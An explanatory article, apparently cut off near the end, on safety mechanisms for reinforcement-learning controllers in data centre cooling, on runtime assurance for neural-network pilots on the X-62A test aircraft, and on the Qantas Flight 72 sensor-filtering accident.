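In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began using a program that only gave advice on cooling. Operators found its recommendations too laborious to carry out and asked for a version that could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described this version, which was already running in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of commands would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded commands in which it had low confidence, checked the best remaining ones against the operators' safety constraints and sent them to the data centre. The local control system then checked them against its own constraints before acting.

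Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the confidence estimate and the double check. The system also monitored the plant continuously for violations and, if one occurred, switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state. The cloud and the plant communicated constantly. Conventional rules served as a backup, and a human operator could override any command or leave AI control at any time.

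The double check provides only partial redundancy. The local system can reject a setpoint outside its permitted range, but Gamble and Gao do not describe a second, independent prediction of temperature. If the networks mispredicted the effect of a permitted command, monitoring would have to detect the error after the temperature had begun to rise.

At launch the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the sites had historically, and nine months later it used around 30% less. Google had confined it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

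It is disputed whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that it was more than a predictive controller. A paper from DeepMind, Google and the building controls company Trane describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The paper's algorithm predicts only 15 minutes ahead, so it differs little from ordinary prediction.

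### Ruling out commands with ten networks

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail how reinforcement learning was used to control two commercial cooling plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on these settings and 24 on later sensor readings. A program can guarantee that it respects the limits on settings by never generating a command that breaks them, but it has to forecast the sensor readings to judge whether they will stay within their limits.

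Every five minutes the program generated up to about 100,000 permitted commands. For each one, ten networks predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each limited reading would reach. The ten had the same architecture, but they started from different random numbers and received the training data in a different order. Such a group is called an ensemble. The idea is that its members will agree where they have seen plenty of data and disagree where they have seen little. With μ as the mean of the ten predictions and σ as their standard deviation, the program kept a command only if

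μ + ασ ≤ u,

where u is the limit and α, which Luo and colleagues set to 1, determines how cautious the filter is. One of their limits kept the chilled water at or below 45°F, or 7.2°C. Suppose the networks predict an average peak of 6.9°C for each of two commands. If σ is 0.2°C for one command, the sum is 7.1°C and it passes. If σ is 0.5°C for the other, the sum is 7.4°C and the program discards it.

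From the remaining commands, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding σ as a penalty. About 5% of the time it instead tried a promising command on which the networks disagreed, to learn from the result. If no command passed the filter, or if a reading broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned to the conventional rules. An operator at Trane then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

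A margin of one standard deviation is thin, because a command that only just passed would break the limit 16% of the time even if σ described the prediction error perfectly and the errors were normally distributed. The filter also checks predictions only 15 minutes ahead, so a command that passes may still lead to an unrecoverable state. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers partly for this reason, since a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours.

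In the live tests, the learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran each plant on alternate days for three months. After matching hours with similar weather and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found savings of 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. The learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits "most of the time", about as often as the conventional one did. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The building managers could accept small violations, but these would be unacceptable where briefly exceeding a limit damages equipment.

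### When the networks share an error

The filter assumes that the networks disagree when they are wrong. Write each network's prediction as

T + b + eᵢ,

where T is the true temperature, b is an error that all ten share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to network i. The standard deviation across the networks depends only on the eᵢ, because b shifts every prediction equally. If the limit is 25°C, a command would really produce 26°C, and all the networks are about 2°C too low with a spread of 0.3°C, the filter calculates 24.3°C and lets the command through. Ten networks trained on the same data resemble the pressure sensors on one plugged tap in the fault tree.

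Luo and colleagues ran into a shared error of this kind. The conventional controller followed fixed rules, so its records repeated many of the same commands. Networks trained on these records often predicted from the sensor readings alone, without using the commands. Their average error was low because the commands had hardly varied, but they were little use for choosing between commands. Ten networks with this flaw could agree closely about the effect of a setting even though none of them had learned it.

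The team found the problem by testing the networks against known relationships, for example that running two chillers at low demand uses more energy than running one. They then selected 50 of the 176 sensor readings as inputs and used only the relevant ones for each group of predictions. They also trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional one.

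A change in the plant can later cause the networks to make the same error. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would produce water 2°F above the limit. Having learned from the old readings, the networks might well agree that the command was safe until new data corrected them.

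Research on learned models of robots shows that disagreement can fail badly after such a change. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict the motion of a block that a simulated robot pushes across a floor. When they made the floor slippery, the networks' prediction error rose to 2.8 times its previous level, but their disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this.

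Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error when the physics has not changed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), it ranked errors fairly well for commands like those of a trained policy (correlation 0.68), but not for random commands (0.03). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Where the training objective settles on a single answer, further training shrinks the disagreement towards zero, even if the data leave the true answer open. None of these studies used a cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly and the sensors measure the relevant quantities directly. Still, they undermine the assumption that a small σ means a reliable prediction.

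The gap between the prediction and what the robot then observed was a better warning in Khan and Šiljak's experiment. It doubled on the slippery floor. The same check in a cooling plant would compare each forecast with the temperature 15 minutes later. The warning arrives only after the command has taken effect, so it is useful only if there is still time to correct the temperature.

### Learning only from logged data

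Luo's controller improved partly by trying unfamiliar commands on a working plant, which the operator of a commercial server room may not allow. *Offline* reinforcement learning avoids such trials by training only on existing records. The algorithm estimates how much reward each command will bring, but for commands missing from the records, some estimates will be too high by chance. Because the algorithm picks the command with the highest estimate, it tends to pick overestimated ones, and training then bases further estimates on these errors.

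Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied offline reinforcement learning to two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the policy sets the fan speed and water valve of each one. The training data covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). The data varied little because PID loops had controlled the units as a group and staff had rarely changed the temperature settings.

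To get more out of the records, Zhan and colleagues built knowledge of the room into the model, so that it does not have to learn the layout from data. A graph neural network represents the sensors and cooling units as points and links those that influence each other, such as neighbouring sensors, or a sensor and a nearby cooling unit.

The model must also satisfy a condition that Zhan and colleagues call time-reversal symmetry. One part, f, predicts how the room's state will change over the next step, and another, g, starts from the later state and predicts the change backwards. If both describe the same step correctly, the two changes are equal and opposite, so f + g = 0. The condition requires only that the two predictions agree about each step, so it can hold even though heat flow is physically irreversible. Unlike ordinary prediction error, this agreement can be checked for commands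 that never appear in the records.

The policy π is trained to maximise, on average over the records,

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − ‖f + g‖².

Q is again the estimated future reward, and λ sets its weight. The second term penalises departures from the recorded command a, and the third penalises commands for which the forward and backward predictions conflict. The policy may therefore depart from past practice, but mainly where the model's two predictions agree.

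Safety enters only through the reward. Each sensor in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, contributes a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)),

where T is its temperature and ρ is the limit. This comes to 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. The penalty has no jump at the limit, and energy savings are tempting, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed and a 10% slower fan uses 27% less. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

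The policy ran for over 2,000 hours in total during 2024, and the temperature stayed below the 25°C limit throughout. For each kilowatt-hour the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy than under PID control. By the rule for failure-free hours, 2,000 hours without a violation is still compatible with an average of one every four weeks. For much of the time, conventionally controlled units also helped to cool the room. In a 14-day test, the policy controlled only four of the room's ten units, and the other six were under conventional control and could compensate if those four cooled too little. The main runs with every unit under the policy lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other.

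A small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit allowed Zhan and colleagues to run harsher trials. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. They compared the new policy with PID, model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model, and four learning algorithms: CCA, designed for data centre cooling; IQL and CQL, which are general offline methods; and FISOR, designed for safety. CCA and CQL saved energy but controlled temperature poorly, so training on records of safe operation does not by itself produce a safe policy. The new policy had no violations and the best efficiency.

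Adding an ensemble might do little to make this policy more cautious. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that separately trained graph networks tend to converge on nearly the same predictions. They attribute this to the way such networks repeatedly average information from neighbouring points. On a network of road sensors, an ensemble of five gave uniformly low uncertainty estimates for traffic speeds. Its predicted probabilities fitted the real speeds worse than a fixed distribution based on the average and spread of the training data.

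Meta instead trained its policy in a physics-based simulator of the building, which can include conditions missing from the records. Since 2021 the policy has set the airflow in a pilot region, using 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average, and temperatures have stayed within specification. This result shows that such a simulator can be good enough, at least when the policy controls a single setpoint, although Zhan and colleagues consider these simulators too costly to calibrate and too inaccurate for server rooms.

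### Comparing the savings

The industry's best-known savings figure is still the cut of up to 40% in cooling energy that Google announced in 2016. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), an August note from the data centre advisory body Uptime Institute, makes a broader objection, which the cases here support: published savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

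| System | What fell | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Energy per unit of cooling | The sites' own past performance | About 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, two plants | Energy use of the chiller plant | Tuned conventional rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Energy use of the air-cooling units, relative to the servers' | Existing PID control | 14–21% |
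| Meta | Energy use of the supply fans | Existing airflow control | 20% |

The reported savings are percentages of different energy totals. In the room where Zhan and colleagues saved 21%, the air-cooling units' electricity use fell from 4.3% to 3.4% of the servers' use, a saving of less than 1% of the servers' electricity. They did not count chillers and cooling towers, but they checked that the water pumps' speed and the incoming water's temperature had stayed steady, which suggests that the policy did not simply move the energy use elsewhere.

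The baselines differ as well. The 20 and 21% results compare one to two days of operation in autumn with 14 hours of PID control in May, chosen for similar server loads. Luo's alternating days control much better for weather and demand. Luo's savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, and the tests ran as the weather cooled, so including a full summer could lower the average. However, Trane had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, and Luo and colleagues expect that an average plant would save more.

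An operator could get a relevant figure by alternating controllers on site, if the sensors are good enough. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, impossible readings and mismatched units in their data. In a June survey by Uptime Institute (2026), three in four vendors said at least some customers were hesitant to deploy AI products because of concerns about data quality.

### Liquid-cooled AI servers

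The systems described so far can usually correct a mistake because air and water warm slowly compared with a five-minute control cycle. Controllers have less time with servers that train AI models, because thousands of processors start work together and their power draw can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Liquid coolant carries the heat away, but according to Phaidra (2026), a company that builds cooling controllers, a PID loop that waits for the coolant to warm up responds three to five minutes late. The processors then slow down to protect themselves. To avoid this, operators keep the coolant colder than necessary.

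Phaidra, led by Jim Gao, a co-author of the 2018 Google article, trained a reinforcement learning controller to respond to the servers' power consumption, which rises before the coolant temperature does. In under ten seconds, it adjusts the units that supply coolant to the racks. In production tests on NVIDIA servers, it cut the temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. The cloud company CoreWeave is now extending it across its liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports a larger improvement on a 100-megawatt cluster, where the overshoot fell from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C.

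These tests don't show how much of the benefit came from learning, because the PID loop reacted only to temperature, while the learned controller also had the power reading. Conventional controllers have long used such early signals too, in what is called feed-forward control, so one with the same power reading would be a fairer comparison.

Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes training a controller in a simulated copy of the cooling system, then letting it learn for several more hours on live servers. The extra learning improved temperature control, but the policy in use is no longer exactly the one that passed its tests in simulation.

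Operators want smaller spikes partly to run warmer coolant and spend less on chilling it. Warmer coolant uses up the margin that the old PID controller needed. NVIDIA's newest servers accept coolant at up to 45°C (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*). Suppose PID control lets the temperature overshoot by 5°C and the learned controller by 1°C. An operator could then raise the normal temperature from 40°C to 44°C. But if the learned controller lost its power readings just before a large job started and handed control back to the PID loop, the coolant could reach 49°C.

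Returning to the old rules was the safe response in Google's 2018 system. Here it is safe only if the coolant is back at 40°C before the next jump in power, which may come within minutes. Otherwise the servers depend on the processors' built-in protection, which slows the processors down regardless of what the cooling controller does.

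## Neural network pilots on the X-62A test aircraft

Since December 2022, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter, over California with human pilots aboard. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base uses the aircraft to test new flight controls. It first flew in modified form in 1992, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025), and later received a system for testing autonomous flight.

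The test school flew the networks without proof that they were safe and relied on runtime assurance, in which equipment monitors the aircraft and disconnects the network if the aircraft nears a limit. In the cooling plants, falling back on the old controller was safe only if it still had enough time to control the temperature, and in a fighter the time available may be only a second or two.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

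The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. An advanced controller does the job but does not have to be trusted. A backup controller, verified in advance, can keep the machine safe, and a monitor decides which of the two is in control. The backup does not have to match the advanced controller's abilities, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The backup for a dogfighting aircraft might only level the wings and hold a steady speed.

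At each step the advanced controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying it out. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it rejects the command and puts the backup in control. The backup can still recover because the machine has not carried out the rejected command.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, applied this rule to a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its backup starts by braking to a stop, which from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. The rover must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and another 0.01 metres allows for what might stick out between two sensor beams. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least

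0.2 + v²/2a + 0.01 metres

away. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second every second, this comes to 0.41 metres. A slower rover may go closer.

These states are only part of the recoverable set, which includes every state from which at least one available command would work. A rover that is too close to an obstacle to stop in time might still be able to swerve, but a backup that begins by braking cannot take advantage of this. A more capable backup would let the advanced controller operate closer to obstacles but would be harder to verify.

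A monitor that checks at intervals also needs a margin for the distance the gap can shrink between checks. Suppose a drone is catching up with another at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. The drone needs 50 metres to match the other's speed. If the monitor checks every half second, the gap may shrink by a further 10 metres before the monitor reacts, so it has to switch at 60 metres plus the separation the operator requires.

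Slagel and White's group at NASA put such delays into a formal proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their rule for a system that switches once has three conditions:

- The system starts in a safe state, with either the advanced controller permitted to run or the backup able to take over.
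- While the advanced controller runs under monitoring, the system stays safe, and whenever the monitor calls for a switch, the backup can handle the situation.
- From any such situation, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

None of these conditions concerns how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so the proof applies to any program, including a neural network, as long as physical assumptions such as a maximum speed are true. Slagel and colleagues note that NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on runtime assurance. ASTM's guidance, F3269, is a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual methods.

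If engineers have to verify the backup in advance, they must keep it fairly simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In their case study with groups of F-16s, the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

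### Handing control back to the policy

The designer has to decide when the policy may resume control after a switch to the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latched from unlatched systems. A latched system leaves the backup in control for longer, until the situation meets set criteria. In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. An unlatched system can switch back and forth frequently. It loses less of the policy's performance, but near a limit the two controllers may alternate rapidly as the policy steers towards the limit and the backup steers away.

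The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control to the policy automatically, but only at a stricter threshold than the one for taking it away. The rover's policy resumes when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is the 0.41 metres needed at top speed plus the 0.4 metres the rover can cover in five control steps. The extra distance keeps the monitor from switching again immediately. For an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, the system instead simulates the policy a short way ahead and returns control if no new switch occurs in the simulation.

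The policy also learns from the commands it proposes while the backup is in charge. A simulation calculates what each command would have done over one time step. A command that would have made the state unrecoverable receives a reward of −20,000, compared with 10,000 for reaching the target.

The rover's backup took control 456 times in 10,000 runs, and the policy received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, while the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of the original training helped less. Eight failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many for a rover without a monitor, and the improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings because the obstacles never moved.

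Another of their experiments compared two ways of using a backup while training a policy to balance a pendulum upright. In one version, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm received a penalty for the original command, and the backup then ended the run safely. Policies trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained the second way never did. Replacing bad commands kept training safe but gave the algorithm no information about which commands were bad.

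### The aircraft's safety trips

According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the X-62A's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits and were proven in the late 1990s, long before the neural networks that now fly the aircraft. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues list quantities that such a system can monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, the load on the airframe, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits on these quantities form a safety envelope smaller than an F-16's normal one, which gives the safety pilot room to recover.

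This is a latched form of Simplex, with a person as part of the backup. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. This is normal even when the switch comes in time, because the aircraft is still moving towards trouble when the backup takes over but has enough room left to recover.

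Gray said the school had rated all these flight tests low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The rating is plausible because the safety trips do not depend on how the experimental controller works. The school had used these trips for more than two decades and left them unchanged for the neural networks.

For the same reason, the rating is not evidence that a policy is safe. Gray called the networks "completely unproven robots". A policy that ran into a limit every few minutes could have received the same rating, as long as the trips and the pilot could deal with it, but it would be useless on an aircraft without that protection.

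A similar limitation applies to certification. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines the US military's airworthiness criteria for a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter. Two of the criteria call for checks that are impractical on a complex network. The paper proposes meeting them largely with evidence about the filter, which is easier to verify. But for the criterion on eliminating hazards, this evidence covers only the hazards the filter was designed to prevent.

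The trips have a similar gap. As Hobbs and colleagues describe them, they monitor the aircraft's own motion but not its distance from other aircraft. An F-16 can be well within its speed and load limits while flying straight at another aircraft.

### Flights since 2022

The first flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says developers loaded their software into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew several times over the following days. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had completed 21 test flights by September 2023.

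Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. Engineers retrained the networks daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Runtime assurance makes this pace possible because the safety of a flight does not depend on the policy's own track record, which would have to be rebuilt after every overnight change.

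In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Flying magazine reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot had just over a second to notice a mistake and react before a collision. The team therefore worked up to these encounters, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then flying offensive ones and only later going nose to nose, according to the school's deputy commandant, quoted in The Washington Times (2024). An earlier AI pilot had beaten a human 5–0 in a simulator, but its training had not covered the rules that keep pilots safe.

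DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights. According to Defense One (2024), DARPA programme manager Ryan Hefron told reporters that the flights were meant to work towards showing that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat.

Counts of flights and software changes are weak evidence of how safely the networks flew. Judging their safety would require the hours flown under each network's control and the number of trips and pilot takeovers. Even if 21 flights passed without a trip, the true trip rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

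The aircraft has since taken on harder tasks. In May 2024 it carried the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour under AI control (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown manoeuvres to evade missiles (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*). In April 2026 agents using a live infrared sensor made 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights (The Aviationist, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

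Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that tests in the same month covered new safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. The software came from 3Laws Robotics, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

AI agents have also begun to fly F-16s from the standard fleet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that a conversion kit lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch, without altering the jet's core software. Such a switch helps only if the pilot recognises the danger in time, whereas a safety trip acts automatically.

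### A hazard analysis of a formation flight

Hobbs and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the Air Force Research Laboratory, analyzed a hypothetical test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A safety filter would change the network's commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range. The safety trips would guard the flight envelope, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

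Hobbs and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method based on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents are failures to control a system and can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For Have Leash, the hazards included flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

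In STPA, the analyst considers four ways in which each command and report in the diagram could be unsafe. For example, a turn to avoid the lead aircraft is dangerous if the filter orders it when the lead is on the side the aircraft would turn towards, fails to order it on a collision course, or orders it too early or too late, or if the turn lasts too long or ends too soon. The analyst then looks for possible causes of each unsafe action and writes requirements to prevent them.

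One of these chains starts with the hazard of the wingman flying too close to the lead. The network could command this because its training did not account for safety limits. The resulting requirement is to penalise violations during training, train with the filter active, or both. The pendulum experiment suggests that the choice matters, since a policy can become dependent on a filter that silently corrects its commands. Have Leash would have flown networks trained with and without the filter.

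The filter itself can also create danger. Suppose the lead is on the wingman's left, but a faulty position report places it on the right. Flying straight would be safe, but the filter turns the wingman left, towards the lead. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to compare its inputs with recent values and with what an aircraft can physically do, and to warn the pilot if the inputs are unreasonable. This check would catch a sudden one-kilometre jump in the reported position but might miss a slow drift. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, false data similarly led a conventional protection system to act against a danger that did not exist.

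The other automatic protection might not help, because the network, the filter and the trips all receive their information about the aircraft from the same source. A fault in that source could cause them all to fail together (a common-cause failure). The safety pilot has an independent source, the view out of the window, and is therefore required to keep the lead in sight and to intervene after losing sight of it for too long. Within 500 feet, the wingman should also stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the pilot can see the lead. The filter does not enforce this rule, so compliance depends on the network's training and on the pilot.

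A third chain concerns switching the filter back on. If a crew member turns it off and the wingman drifts too close to the lead, the filter may find no safe command when it is switched back on. As with the Simplex rule, the cockpit interface must therefore check the separation and warn the crew before they reactivate the filter.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The main argument for STPA is that it finds accidents in which no component fails. In one scenario from the analysis, a filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. A command for 500 feet per second (296 knots) would then be read as 500 knots. Both components would be working as designed, so their failure rates would not reflect the error.

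An experienced analyst could put the same mistake in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first. STPA helps analysts find such mistakes by having them ask the same questions about every signal. Here it showed that the original design needed six more signals, including status reports to the crew and records of what the network and filter had done. The method still depends on the quality of the diagram and the analyst's judgement. Some of the requirements it produces do little more than restate the problem, such as one that the monitor must report its correct status to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as at an early research stage.

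STPA gives no probabilities, and Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether the filter makes the flight safer. Suppose the network would cause a collision once in 1,000 flights and the filter prevents 99% of these. If false position reports made the filter cause a collision once in 500 flights, it would cause about twice as many collisions as it prevented. STPA identifies both causes of collision but not which is more frequent.

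Component failure counts would not settle the matter either, because they leave out the design errors that STPA is meant to find. But sensors and radio links have failure records, so an analyst can combine the two methods by attaching failure rates to the STPA scenarios that begin with one of them failing.

Flight tests could supply some of the missing rates. The Have Leash plan includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network, and others in which the lead aircraft is simulated, so a missed danger would harm nobody. If the filter handled 300 scripted approaches without a miss, its miss rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to similar approaches with similar data. To measure how often the filter steers towards the lead, the test would also have to include false position reports.

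## Qantas Flight 72, where envelope protection acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed the aircraft's nose down in cruise in response to a stall that was not happening, injuring at least 119 people. None of the software was learned, but the accident matters for learned controllers because every safety envelope relies on accurate information about the machine's state, and on this flight that information was wrong. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of a three-year investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces both manoeuvres to the way the computers filtered a single measurement.

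### Two sudden dives

The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Three identical air data units each supplied the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

At 12:40:26 local time, brief false values, or spikes, began to appear in unit 1's readings. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Over the next two minutes the pilots heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, all false. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, so the captain flew by the first officer's displays and the standby instruments, which stayed steady. Switching off unit 1's air data would have prevented what followed, but the crew received no message instructing them to do so.

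At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4° below the horizontal. The captain pulled back on the control stick at once, but the computers' command overrode it for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed at 12:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

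At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured and another 39 received hospital treatment, but nobody died. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. They and the people who were standing were injured more often and more severely than those wearing seat belts.

### How the computers filtered the angle of attack

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, so one wrong value could do little harm. The median was unsuitable for angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three values to find errors.

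They made this comparison 25 times a second, according to these rules:

- If any unit differed from the median by more than a threshold for over 1 second, the computers ignored its air data for the rest of the flight.
- If unit 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 for one sample, without checking it against the median or limiting how far it could jump.
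- They then returned to normal averaging, which limited how fast the result could change.

The rules coped with a value that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted away and one that spiked once. They failed if a second spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, and the second coincided with the one sample that they accepted unchecked. Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulation with this sequence:

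| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| Second spike ends, about 0.4 seconds later | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The false angle of 26° activated two protective functions. Stall protection moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 4°. A function that counteracts the nose's tendency to rise at high speed added another 6°. The limit on the rate of change, which normally softens errors, prolonged this one by slowing the angle's return to its true value.

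Averaging also weakened a range check. The computers would have switched to a mode without stall protection if the average had exceeded 30°, but it stayed below that limit even though the spike was far above it. But the switch would have removed only the 4° command, because the other function also worked in that mode.

The binary pattern for 50.6° matched the one for the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet. The ATSB concluded that unit 1's processor had probably been attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit's self-tests did not check for this error, so it marked the false angles as valid and sent them to the computers. The ATSB had too little evidence to establish what started the fault, though a high-energy particle striking a chip was one possibility.

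### Three units and one algorithm

Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight, so the aircraft always had enough data to detect the false angle. The flaw was in the rule that all three primary flight computers used to combine the three values. Each computer had two channels that made the same calculations and compared results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the flaw, a common-cause failure that extra hardware could not prevent.

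The two channels disagreed during the first dive because they sampled the units at slightly different moments, so the system took elevator control away from computer 1. Computer 2 was in charge two and a half minutes later, when it commanded the second dive using the same algorithm. The system switched to the mode without stall protection only after further disagreements.

### A rare event and an incomplete safety assessment

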